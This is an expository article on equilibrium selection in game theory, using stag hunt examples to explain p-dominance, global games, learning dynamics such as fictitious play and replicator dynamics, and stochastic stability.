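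Suppose the hunters can also go after a deer, which gives each of them 4 if both hunt it and nothing otherwise. Against a partner who hunts hare at least half the time, stag gives at most 2.5 and deer at most 2, so hare is still the best response. Hare is therefore 1/2-dominant in the larger game.

The threshold is one half because a hunter at the boundary knows only that the partner will take the established action with probability one half. If that action is 1/2-dominant, it is the hunter's best response whatever the partner does otherwise. Ties aside, a game can have at most one 1/2-dominant action, and some have none. In the earlier circular game with actions A, B and C, for example, each action is only 3/4-dominant.

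The same measure helps explain why common knowledge matters. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on. According to Morris and Shin, if it is common *p*-belief that players are in a particular game, they can play any *p*-dominant equilibrium of that game. Common 0.6-belief would therefore be enough for stag, and common 0.4-belief for hare. But in their example with small private errors, the fact that the payoff from cooperating exceeds a given level is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half.

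Kajii and Morris used *p*-dominance in 1997 to study which equilibria survive small doubts of any kind. They called an equilibrium robust if every game in which the payoffs are almost certainly the original ones has an equilibrium in which players almost always act as they do in the original equilibrium. They proved that an equilibrium is robust if the players' values of *p* add up to no more than 1. All-hare meets this condition because its values add up to 0.8. With three players, the values must average one third or less to meet the condition, so 1/2-dominance is no longer enough.

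### Currency attacks and runs by lenders

Economists adopted global games to study crises that can be self-reinforcing. In a 1998 model by Morris and Shin, a central bank holds its currency at a fixed rate while many speculators decide whether to bet against it. Each attacker pays a fee and profits if the bank abandons the fixed rate, which happens if a large enough share of speculators attack. The stronger the economy, the larger that share must be. If everyone knows exactly how strong the economy is, a general attack and no attack are both equilibria over a middle range of strengths.

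If speculators observe the economy's strength with a small error, the model has only one equilibrium. A speculator whose observation is exactly at the cut-off for attacking considers every attacking share from none to all equally likely. If the bank gives up when a share *a* attacks, this speculator estimates that the attack will succeed with probability 1 − *a*. Suppose a successful attack pays 10 and the fee for attacking is 2. Speculators then attack whenever *a* is below 0.8, so the currency falls even when 79 percent of them must attack to bring it down. Larger reserves make an attack less likely even if the bank never spends them, because each speculator expects fewer others to join.

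Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, apply the method to a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers. Each of many lenders has $10 with a borrower. A lender who stays gains $1 if the borrower survives and loses the $10 if not, and one who withdraws breaks even. Staying therefore makes sense only if the chance of survival is at least 10/11. Suppose the borrower can survive the withdrawal of up to a third of the lenders. A lender who considers every share of lenders staying equally likely then puts the chance of survival at only 1/3. The theory therefore predicts that everyone withdraws, whereas Summers thought the equilibrium in which everyone stays would be much more robust in this case than if a single withdrawal made the borrower fail.

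Many people would share Summers's intuition, and though it isn't data, it gives a reason to doubt that lenders hold such agnostic beliefs. Laboratory subjects do often switch at a threshold in games of this kind, which gives the threshold behaviour some support.

### When players share information

We get even odds at the boundary by assuming that the hunters have no prior information about *t*. If both instead hear the same public forecast, a hunter whose signal is well above the forecast will suspect that the signal contains a positive error and that the partner's signal is lower. Beliefs at the boundary then depend on the forecast, and if the forecast is precise enough, the game again has several equilibria.

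Morris and Shin worked out how precise it must be when the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let σ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the private errors and τ that of the forecast's error. With the stag hunt's payoffs, there is a single equilibrium for every possible forecast only if

25 × (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

Suppose σ is 0.1. If τ is 0.5, the left side is about 2, which is below 2π (about 6.3), so the equilibrium is unique. If τ is 0.25, the left side is about 34. With a forecast of 3, the hunters then choose stag in one equilibrium whenever they expect the hare to be worth less than about 4.9, and in another only if they expect it to be worth practically nothing. The forecast brings back several equilibria even though its typical error is two and a half times that of the private signals.

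This is a serious limitation, because people who need to coordinate often share news, prices or a common history. Public information may also influence them for reasons beyond its content. Morris and Shin cite a 1998 study by Michael Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. He found that companies pay a premium to reach its huge audience when they sell products people want partly because others have them, such as computers and beer, but not when they sell products like batteries.

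*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) gives two conditions for a unique outcome that do not refer to the relative precision of public and private signals. The published version (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) traces selection to rank beliefs, meaning the probability a player gives to having a higher payoff parameter than the opponent. If players are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, and nearly certain of that certainty at every further level, only one action is rationalizable. This explains why selection works when it does, but whether real players hold such beliefs is an empirical question.

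### When the shape of the errors matters

In games with two players and two actions, the selected equilibrium does not depend on how the errors are distributed. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the theory in 2003 to any number of players and actions, provided that each player wants to choose a higher action when others do. As the errors vanish, only one combination of strategies survives, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed.

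The equilibrium selected can depend on the distribution of the errors. Carlsson found an example with three players and two actions in 1989, and a later example has two players and four actions. The problem also arises in a version of the currency model with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information. If an equilibrium is robust in Kajii and Morris's sense and the theory selects a unique outcome, it selects that equilibrium whatever the distribution of errors. In other games, an economist would need to know this distribution to predict the outcome, and nobody observes it directly.

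### Selecting any outcome by changing beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz make a more general objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). They argue that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected only because of the particular kind of doubt that Carlsson and van Damme introduced. One of their illustrations adapts a 1989 example by Ariel Rubinstein, with payoffs equivalent to those of the running stag hunt example.

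A hare is worth either 3 or 7, with equal probability, and only the first hunter learns which. If it is worth 3, her computer automatically sends a message to the second hunter's computer, and the two computers keep replying to each other until a message is lost. Each message has a one in two chance of being lost. After many messages, both hunters know that the hare is worth 3, know that the other knows it, and so on through many layers.

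Both hunters still hunt hare. The first hunter certainly does if the hare is worth 7. If the second hunter receives no message, he thinks it twice as likely that the hare is worth 7 as that a message was lost, so he hunts hare too. If the first hunter sends a message and gets no reply, she thinks it twice as likely that her message was lost as that the reply was. She therefore expects him to hunt hare with probability at least 2/3, so hunting stag is worth at most 1.67 to her. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through.

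If the 7 is replaced with −1, the first hunter certainly hunts stag when the hare is worth −1, and the same steps imply that every later hunter expects the partner to hunt stag with a probability of at least 2/3. The expected payoff from stag is then at least 3.33, more than the 3 from hare, so everyone hunts stag. After a hundred messages, the hunters in both versions know that the hare is worth 3, know that they both know it, and so on for a hundred layers. Their choices differ because of the other possible value, 7 or −1, which arises only at deeper layers.

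Weinstein and Yildiz assume that each action would be dominant under some payoffs the players consider possible. They prove that, for any rationalizable action, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to the original ones, through any finite number of layers, under which that action is the only rationalizable one. A prediction is therefore robust to all such changes only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. In the stag hunt both actions are rationalizable, so neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance gives a robust prediction.

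One reply is that the messages example changes more than the hunters' beliefs about each other's beliefs, because before any message goes out, the hare has only an even chance of being worth 3. Kajii and Morris require the original payoffs to be almost certain from the start, and small doubts can then still select hare but not stag. If the other value is rare and messages almost always arrive, each hunter thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the partner is one step behind. That is enough for hare to spread from one step to the next, since a hunter will choose hare if the partner does so with probability 0.4. It is not enough for stag, which requires a probability of 0.6 that the partner chooses stag.

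Weinstein and Yildiz accept that sharper predictions are possible when players start from a commonly known distribution of payoffs. But they think that many real situations have no such starting point and that a researcher can observe only the first few layers of people's beliefs.

Weinstein and Yildiz's result relaxes every assumption that players have common knowledge of the payoffs. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) considers this an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For instance, if hunters all know that a hare is never worth less than nothing or more than a share of a stag, neither version of the messages example works. Carlsson and van Damme's argument does not apply either, since it also relies on signals at which one action is dominant.

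## Learning without mistakes: the starting point decides

Players can settle on an equilibrium by reasoning only if they share expectations or have a particular kind of doubt about the payoffs. Learning models make weaker assumptions about the players, who each follow a simple rule for revising their choices. In the simplest models nobody departs from the rule, so the rule and the starting point together determine the outcome. Rare mistakes can move a population from one equilibrium to another, and theorists study them using stochastic stability.

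### Three learning rules

Let *x* again be the share of stag hunters in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Under the best-response dynamic, a small fraction of the population reconsiders at every moment, and everyone who does so switches to the choice that currently pays most. The share of stag hunters then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *x*,

where *b* is 1 when stag is the best response and 0 when hare is.

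Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, describes players who keep records. Two hunters meet repeatedly, and each treats the frequency of the other's past choices as the probability of the next one and plays a best response to it. If *x*(*t*) is the share of the first *t* rounds in which a hunter chose stag, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = (*t* × *x*(*t*) + *b*(*t*)) / (*t* + 1),

where *b*(*t*) is 1 if the hunter now chooses stag and 0 otherwise. Each new round counts for less as the record grows, so beliefs change more and more slowly. Apart from this slowing down, fictitious play closely follows the best-response dynamic, according to Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*.

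The replicator dynamic, which ties a strategy's growth to how far its payoff exceeds the average, comes from biology, where payoffs stand for numbers of offspring. In the stag hunt the average payoff is 5*x*² + 3(1 − *x*), so

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(5*x* − average payoff) = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 3).

*Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) explains that the same equation describes people who imitate one another. Each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone chosen at random, and copies a more successful person with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. A choice that nobody currently makes can never spread by imitation, because there is nobody to copy, but it can spread under the best-response dynamic.

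### One population

All three rules put the boundary between the two basins at 0.6. Golman and Page show that the best-response and replicator dynamics always move in the same direction in a symmetric game with two actions, because the share of stag hunters can only rise or fall and both rules favour the action with the higher payoff. Only the speed differs. At a share of 0.65, the best-response dynamic adds stag hunters at a rate of 0.35 per unit of time, and the replicator dynamic at 0.057.

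The risk-dominant equilibrium therefore has the larger basin under all these rules. Stability alone does not separate the two equilibria. Hofbauer points out in *Equilibrium Selection* that every strict equilibrium attracts all sufficiently close starting points under any adaptive rule.

### Two populations

Players often come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers. Suppose every hunt pairs a villager with a visitor. A share *x* of the villagers and a share *y* of the visitors hunt stag. Villagers care only about what visitors do, and the other way round, so the replicator equations become

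d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*y* − 3)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(5*x* − 3).

A starting point is now a point in a square. If both groups' shares of stag hunters start above 0.6, they rise until everyone hunts stag. If both start below 0.6, they fall until everyone hunts hare. If one starts above and the other below, the higher share falls and the lower one rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses 0.6 first.

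Dividing one equation by the other removes time and separates the two variables:

(5*x* − 3)/(*x*(1 − *x*)) d*x* = (5*y* − 3)/(*y*(1 − *y*)) d*y*.

The left side integrates to −3 ln *x* − 2 ln(1 − *x*), and the right side to the same expression in *y*. The ratio of *x*³(1 − *x*)² to *y*³(1 − *y*)² therefore stays constant along any path. The boundary between the basins consists of paths that end at the mixed equilibrium (0.6, 0.6), where the ratio is 1, so on the boundary

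*x*³(1 − *x*)² = *y*³(1 − *y*)².

The diagonal *x* = *y* also satisfies this equation, but paths along it lead away from the mixed equilibrium. The boundary is the other solution, a curve that runs from (0, 1) through (0.6, 0.6) to (1, 0). The curve passes through (0.4, 0.78), so if 40 percent of villagers hunt stag at the start, more than 78 percent of visitors must do so for the two groups to reach all-stag.

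All-stag's basin, the area above the curve, covers 35.5 percent of the square by numerical integration, compared with 40 percent of the starting points in a single population. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) gives a short proof that this share must be less than half. Wherever *x* + *y* = 1, both *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) equal *xy*, so *x* + *y* changes at the rate *xy*(5*y* − 3 + 5*x* − 3) = −*xy*. The sum falls at every point of this line inside the square, so no path can cross the line upwards, and all-hare's basin contains the half of the square below it.

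*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions* (2014) uses the same kind of conserved quantity for a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. The boundary is part of an ellipse, and all-stag's basin covers about 26 percent of starting points.

The best-response dynamic divides the square differently. If *x* starts below 0.6 and *y* above it, the share of villagers who hunt hare and the share of visitors who hunt stag shrink at the same proportional rate. *x* reaches 0.6 before *y* does if *y* starts above 1.5(1 − *x*), so the boundary is a straight line and all-stag's basin is 4/15 of the square, or 26.7 percent. The agreement between learning rules in two-action games therefore holds for one population but not for two.

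Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic can lead to different equilibria from the same starting point. Suppose two hunters, Ada and Ben, use fictitious play, and that in twenty earlier hunts Ada chose stag 7 times and Ben 17 times. Ada expects Ben to choose stag with probability 0.85, so she hunts stag. Ben expects Ada to choose it with probability 0.35, so he hunts hare. After nine more hunts, Ada has chosen stag 16 times out of 29 and Ben 17 times out of 29. Both frequencies are now below 0.6, so both hunt hare from then on. Under the replicator dynamic, a population of villagers that starts with a stag share of 0.35 and a population of visitors that starts at 0.85 both end up hunting stag. Few visitors hunt hare at first, so other visitors rarely meet one to copy, and the share of villagers hunting stag has time to reach 0.6.

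With two populations, an equilibrium that is not risk dominant can also have the larger basin. Suppose a hare is worth 3 to villagers and 1.5 to visitors, so villagers need a 0.6 chance of stag and visitors a 0.3 chance. The product of deviation losses is 2 × 3.5 = 7 at all-stag and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 at all-hare, so all-stag is risk dominant. Multiplying every payoff to villagers by 100 also multiplies both products by 100, so all-stag remains risk dominant. But under the replicator dynamic, villagers then adjust 100 times as fast. They settle on stag or hare before the visitors have moved much, and the visitors follow. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether more than 60 percent of visitors hunted stag at the start, so all-stag's basin covers close to 40 percent of starting points.

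Zhang and Hofbauer (2015) proved in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* that the equilibrium with the largest basin is either risk dominant or the one players reach when both populations start evenly split. In the example, an even split leads to all-hare.

### Three or more actions

With a third action, the learning rule can matter a great deal even in a single population. Golman and Page constructed a family of games in which the best-response and replicator dynamics lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. One member of the family has these payoffs to the player who chooses the action on the left:

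| | if the other chooses P | if the other chooses Q | if the other chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Q | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone choosing P and everyone choosing Q are both strict equilibria. If a third of the population starts on each action, the payoffs are about −3 for P, about −331 for Q and 0 for R.

Under the best-response dynamic, everyone who reconsiders switches to R at first, so the shares of P and Q shrink together. P's payoff stays negative because P loses so much against Q. Once fewer than 0.2 percent of players choose P, the large loss it inflicts on Q hardly matters, and Q's payoff exceeds R's. The population then moves to Q.

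Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the population average, which is about −111 at the start. P's payoff is far higher, so P spreads while Q rapidly disappears. Once Q is gone, P's payoff is also higher than R's, and the population ends up choosing P.

The two rules reach different equilibria from at least 64 percent of the starting points in this game. If the payoffs are built from 100 instead of 10, this share rises to at least 96 percent. The best-response dynamic usually leads to Q, even though P strongly risk dominates Q: a player loses 999 by switching from P to Q and 12 by switching from Q to P.

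Golman and Page acknowledge that such games are unlikely to arise in the real world. In a more ordinary three-action game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments, the two rules disagree on only a small fraction of starting points. The extreme example proves that risk dominance does not always predict which basin is larger, but it gives little indication of how often the prediction fails.

The contrast is easier to interpret in stag hunts with several ways to cooperate. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) uses the best-response dynamic to model individual learning and the replicator dynamic to model cultural learning, in which people copy those who do well. Suppose hunters can go after a stag, a boar or a hare. A stag or boar hunter gets 1 plus 5 times the share of the population hunting the same animal, and a hare hunter always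 gets 3. Hunting stag or boar therefore beats hunting hare only if more than 40 percent of the population hunts that animal.

Suppose 39 percent hunt stag, 31 percent boar and 30 percent hare. The payoffs are 2.95 for stag, 2.55 for boar and 3 for hare. Individual learners all switch to hare, which ends both kinds of cooperation. Cultural learners move toward actions with above-average payoffs. The average is 2.84, so stag and hare gain hunters and boar loses them. The share of stag hunters soon passes 40 percent, stag becomes the best choice, and everyone ends up hunting it. Golman and Page prove that, with two or more cooperative actions, each cooperative equilibrium's basin under cultural learning contains its whole basin under individual learning and is larger.

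Adding a way to exploit others widens the gap. In another of their games, some hunters cooperate naively and others prey on them:

| | if the other hunts hare | if the other hunts stag | if the other preys | if the other is naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Prey on the naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cooperate naively | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

If a quarter of the population starts with each strategy, the payoff is 25 for preying, 3.5 for hunting stag, 2 for hunting hare and −25 for naive cooperation. Individual learners all become predators. By the time too few victims are left for preying to be worthwhile, only 2 percent of the population hunts stag. Hunting stag then yields 1.2, less than hunting hare, so everyone moves to hare. Cultural learners also copy the predators at first, but hunting stag yields more than the average payoff of about 1.4,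 so it keeps spreading and eventually takes over.

Larger stakes widen the difference between cultural and individual learners. If the gains from both cooperation and predation grow without limit, and those from predation grow faster, cultural learners almost always end up cooperating and individual learners almost never do. Adding cooperative actions can hurt both kinds of learner. If the payoff from hare is more than 3 and the number of possible cooperative actions keeps growing, each action starts with so few followers that both learning rules lead to hare from almost every starting point.

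These results make it important to know how people learn, but the evidence is inconclusive. Golman and Page cite laboratory work by Cheung and Friedman that favours learning from beliefs over the replicator dynamic, but other studies find that the rules fit the data about equally well. Outside the laboratory, new practices often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Imitation produces this pattern, either alone or mixed with individual learning, but individual learning alone does not.

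Real populations probably contain mixtures of learning rules, and the outcome under a mixture may not lie between the outcomes under each rule. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* proves, for one class of coordination games, that giving even a small role to a second learning rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

### Changing how players evaluate payoffs

All the rules so far compare average payoffs. The basins also change if players score their options differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply a different scoring rule to the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0 and 3. Their model draws on Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives. Before acting, a hunter plans by repeatedly adjusting both her intended choice and her prediction of her partner's choice.

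She treats each of her own options as a hypothesis about the partner and reads its payoffs as the observations it predicts. Stag, with payoffs of 5 and 0, predicts five stag choices by the partner. Hare, with payoffs of 3 and 3, predicts three stag choices and three hare choices. If she currently thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *y*, the score of each option is the logarithm of the probability of the observations it predicts:

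score of stag = 5 ln *y*

score of hare = 3 ln *y* + 3 ln(1 − *y*).

The two scores are equal when *y*² = (1 − *y*)³, so *y* is about 0.430 instead of the usual 0.600. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, stag now scores −3.5 and hare −4.2, so the hunter favours stag. More than half of all starting points lead to all-stag, but hare remains risk dominant because risk dominance depends only on the payoffs.

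The shift depends on the model leaving out how many orders the choices can come in. Three stag and three hare choices are twenty times as likely in any order as in one particular order. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that including this factor would move the threshold. With these payoffs, the threshold would rise to about 0.71, and all-hare would again have the larger basin.

Oddly, their scoring also leads players to choose the worse action in games where one action is best whatever the other player does. They cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but defect in a game where cooperating is always better for both. The model shows that basins depend on how learners evaluate their options, but it gives little reason to expect that people will hunt stag.

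Players can also depart from average payoffs by giving more weight to bad outcomes. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) studies players who do this while still keeping records of each other's choices. One measure they use is conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst half.

A hunter who judges each choice by its average payoff over the worst half of outcomes needs more confidence that the partner will hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability 0.8, the worst half consists of a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and a 30 percent chance of getting 5, which averages 3, the same as hare. The threshold therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and in a single population of such hunters the share of starting points that lead to all-stag falls from 40 to 20 percent.

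Liang and colleagues show that fictitious play still converges in games with two players and two actions each. Their first result covers players whose preference between the actions changes only once as the other player becomes more likely to choose a given action, as in this example. They extend it to preferences that change any finite number of times. In all these two-action games, players reach an equilibrium in which each choice is best by the player's own measure. If one player has three actions, convergence can fail. In their counterexample, the player with two actions uses conditional value-at-risk, the other maximises the average payoff, and the continuous-time version of the process never converges. Ordinary fictitious play converges in games of this size, barring special ties in the payoffs.

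### When learning never reaches an equilibrium

Stag hunts belong to a class of games in which learning reliably reaches an equilibrium. They have a potential, which is a function of all the players' choices. When one player alone switches, the potential changes by exactly what that player gains or loses. In the running example, the potential is 2 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. If one player hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gains 2 by switching to stag, and the potential rises from 0 to 2. Sandholm explains that the potential rises under any rule that tends to favour strategies with higher payoffs, so the population must eventually come to rest. If it can rest only at equilibria under that rule, it reaches one.

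Even then, beliefs may converge without the players coordinating. Suppose two drivers use fictitious play to choose a side of the road. One has a record of slightly more lefts than rights, and the other has the reverse. Each picks the side that the other has used more often, so they choose different sides, and each driver's record then tips the other way. This repeats every round. Both records approach an even split, which matches the mixed equilibrium, but the drivers never choose the same side.

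In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game in which beliefs do not converge either. Two players, a chaser and a runner, each choose 1, 2 or 3. The chaser wins a point by choosing the same number as the runner, and the runner wins a point by choosing the number after the chaser's, with 1 following 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

Suppose both start by choosing 1. The runner notices that the chaser favours 1 and moves to 2. The chaser keeps choosing 1 until the runner's record contains more 2s than 1s, then moves to 2 as well. The runner moves to 3, and the cycle continues. Each time, new choices have to outweigh a longer record, so the runs grow longer and the frequencies never settle. The players do better than at the equilibrium, because every round has a winner, while at the equilibrium a third of rounds have no winner.

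In other games, many learning rules fail to reach equilibrium. Sandholm describes a game with four actions arranged in a ring. An action loses 1 against the one opposite it, earns nothing against itself or one neighbour, and earns a small amount *e* against the other neighbour. When *e* is positive, the only equilibrium has a quarter of the population choosing each action. When *e* is zero, the game has a potential, and from most starting points the population moves to states where only neighbouring actions are in use. All those states are equilibria when *e* is zero, but none is when *e* is slightly positive. The population still moves towards them, but then keeps moving near them, far from the only equilibrium. This happens under every continuous rule that tends to favour better-paid actions and rests only at equilibria.

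Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no rule of the usual kind can always avoid such failures. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on their own payoffs and on everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no smooth rule of this kind leads to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

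Their argument concerns a player who is indifferent between two actions, given how the others behave. Any mixture of the two that she plays could be part of an equilibrium, depending on the other players' payoffs. Her learning rule cannot depend on those payoffs, so it must always leave her mixture unchanged in case play is already at an equilibrium. Nothing then directly corrects her mixture if it drifts from its equilibrium value. In a game with three players, this makes the equilibrium unstable.

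Letting players use one another's payoffs does not fully solve the problem. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis and colleagues considered continuous rules under which players stay put at every equilibrium, with no limit on what the players know. They used topology to prove that, in some games, every such rule fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. The proof uses games with exact ties between payoffs, so a small change to the payoffs could remove the difficulty. Their second theorem concerns approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. When that amount is small enough, there are games in which no such rule reaches an approximate equilibrium from every starting point, and these games are not rare special cases.

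## Learning with rare mistakes: stochastic stability

When learners never make mistakes, a population that has settled on hunting hare will hunt hare forever. But people sometimes choose badly, experiment, or are replaced by newcomers who don't know what others are doing. If such mistakes keep happening, a population can leave any equilibrium, and the one it plays most in the long run no longer depends on where it started.

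The standard notion of stability in biology covers one disturbance at a time. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants cannot invade a population that uses it, and both stag and hare pass this test. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that this concept fails to capture long-run stability when a system is subject to random shocks. A population of stag hunters will recover from one small group of hare hunters, but several groups may arrive before it has recovered and push the share of stag hunters below 0.6.

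### One long-run distribution

Suppose every hunter who reconsiders picks the worse choice with a small probability *e*. Any number of hunters may make mistakes in a row, so the population can get from any state to any other. A process with this property and a finite number of states has exactly one long-run distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state. According to Sandholm, these shares are also the probabilities of finding the population in each state far in the future, wherever it starts.

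A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time in this distribution stays above zero in the limit as *e* shrinks towards zero. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, explains that the limiting distribution is always one of the long-run distributions possible without mistakes, such as staying in all-stag or staying in all-hare, so making mistakes ever rarer selects among them.

Selten's trembling-hand test also used vanishing mistakes, but it ruled out neither the stag nor the hare equilibrium. Blume points out that those trembles exist only in the players' reasoning. In a population that learns, hunters actually make mistakes, and enough mistakes close together change everyone else's best response.

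Sandholm explains that, over any fixed period, a large enough population stays close to the path it would follow if chance played no part. Its starting point can therefore determine its behaviour for a very long time, even though mistakes make the long-run distribution independent of that starting point.

### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, built mistakes into the choices of individuals. Their model has three assumptions:

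- Inertia: not everybody revises their choice at the same time.
- Myopia: those who revise choose the best response to what the population is doing now, without trying to predict what it will do later.
- Mutation: each player occasionally changes to a choice picked at random.

Inertia makes myopia more reasonable. If only a few people change at a time, a choice that is best today will probably still be good tomorrow.

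Their example is a dormitory with ten students, each of whom uses one of two kinds of computer. Students who meet can work together only if their computers match. They get 2 each if they both use the better kind, 1 each if they both use the other kind, and nothing if their computers differ. The better kind is the best response if more than a third of the students use it, which means at least four of the ten.

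If everyone uses the worse computer, four students must switch by mistake before the others benefit from following. If everyone uses the better one, seven must switch. When each student makes a mistake with probability *e*, the chance that four particular students do so at once is *e*⁴, and for seven it is *e*⁷. With a mistake rate of 10 percent, these chances are one in ten thousand and one in ten million. As mistakes become rarer, the second chance shrinks much faster than the first, and the students spend almost all their time using the better computer.

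Kandori and colleagues proved that in symmetric games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria in which the players match, a large population selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. That equilibrium is also payoff-dominant whenever both actions have the same worst payoff. This is true in the computer example, where both worst payoffs are 0, but not in the stag hunt, where the worst payoff is 0 from stag and 3 from hare.

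### Eleven stag hunters

Eleven hunters play the stag hunt, each responding to the share of stag hunters in the whole population. Since 0.6 × 11 is 6.6, stag is the best response when at least seven hunt stag. Starting from all-hare, seven hunters must choose stag by mistake before the others want to join them. Starting from all-stag, five mistakes are enough, because they leave only six stag hunters. As the mistake rate *e* falls, the long-run odds of all-stag against all-hare therefore shrink like *e*⁷/*e*⁵ = *e*².

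The odds can be calculated exactly if one hunter revises at a time, as in Blume's version of the model. Each change then raises or lowers the number of stag hunters by one. In the long run, moves from *k* stag hunters to *k* + 1 must be as frequent as moves back, so the share of time spent at *k* + 1 divided by the share spent at *k* equals the rate of moving up divided by the rate of moving down.

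The rate of moving up from *k* is proportional to the number of hare hunters, 11 − *k*, times the chance that one who revises picks stag. The rate of moving down from *k* + 1 is proportional to *k* + 1 times the chance of picking hare. This gives three cases:

- If *k* is 0 to 5, moving up takes a mistake and moving down does not, so the ratio is (11 − *k*)/(*k* + 1) × *e*/(1 − *e*).
- If *k* is 6, both moves are mistakes, so the ratio is 5/7.
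- If *k* is 7 to 10, only moving down takes a mistake, so the ratio is (11 − *k*)/(*k* + 1) × (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Multiplying all eleven ratios takes us from all-hare to all-stag. The fractions (11 − *k*)/(*k* + 1) multiply to 1. Six factors of *e*/(1 − *e*) and four factors of (1 − *e*)/*e* remain, so

share of all-stag / share of all-hare = (*e*/(1 − *e*))².

If hunters make mistakes 5 percent of the time, all-hare is 361 times as common as all-stag. At 1 percent it is 9,801 times as common.

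These figures are for mistakes that are equally likely in both directions. Blume shows that the limit is the same when one direction is more likely, as long as both kinds of mistake occur. But mistakes may then have to be very rare for the limit to be a good guide. Suppose that hunters choose at random 10 percent of the time, and that a random choice is stag nine times out of ten. By the same calculation, all-stag is then about 800 times as common as all-hare. All-hare is more common only when hunters choose at random less than about 0.45 percent of the time.

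### Why risk dominance decides games with two actions

The general proof uses the same comparison for any symmetric coordination game with two actions and *N* players. If θ is the threshold for the first action, it takes about θ*N* mistakes to start everyone moving towards that action and about (1 − θ)*N* to start them moving away from it.

Blume describes a way to turn these counts into long-run shares. The method uses only the moments when the population is at one of the two equilibria, which leaves a process that jumps between two states. Let *f* be the chance that a population at all-hare visits all-stag before it next returns to all-hare, and *g* the chance of the opposite move. Over a long time, the two kinds of move must be equally frequent, so the share of all-stag divided by the share of all-hare is *f*/*g*.

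For small *e*, *f* is roughly a constant times *e* to the power θ*N*, and *g* is roughly a constant times *e* to the power (1 − θ)*N*. If θ is above one half, *f* shrinks faster than *g* as *e* approaches zero, and the population spends almost all its time at the second equilibrium. The second equilibrium is risk dominant under the same condition. The constants depend on the order in which people revise and the number of ways to pick who makes the mistakes, but do not affect the limit.

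The population must be large enough that rounding to whole players doesn't affect the result. In a stag hunt with three players, stag is the best response if at least two hunt it, so leaving either equilibrium takes two mistakes and both are stochastically stable. With four players, leaving all-hare takes three mistakes and leaving all-stag takes two, so only all-hare is stochastically stable.

### Learning from a sample of the past

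In Kandori and colleagues' model, players know what everyone is currently doing. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that a group can learn to coordinate with much less information. In Young's model, called adaptive play, new pairs of players meet in each period. Each player usually plays a best response to a random sample of what people in the other role did recently, but occasionally makes a mistake.

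Suppose a villager and a visitor hunt together each period, people remember the last 20 hunts, and each hunter learns what happened in a sample of nine of them. If everyone hunted hare in all 20, every sample contains only hare, so without mistakes everyone will keep hunting hare. This is how a convention sustains itself in Young's model.

The two drivers whose fictitious play kept them on different sides of the road can also escape this deadlock if they respond to random samples instead of full records. They will eventually draw samples that lead them to the same side, and after enough such rounds, the memory contains only choices of that side.

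To upset the hare convention, visitors must hunt stag by mistake six times within a short period. A villager who hears about all six will hunt stag, since six out of nine is above 0.6. Once several villagers have done so, visitors may hear about them and hunt stag too, and the stag convention can take over without further mistakes. Upsetting the stag convention takes only four mistakes, because they leave five stags out of nine, which is below 0.6. All-hare is therefore stochastically stable as well, although the hunters know only part of a short history.

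### Comparing several conventions with trees

With two conventions, it is enough to compare how many mistakes it takes to move from each to the other. With three or more, the population may reach one convention by way of another, so Young's method accounts for every route.

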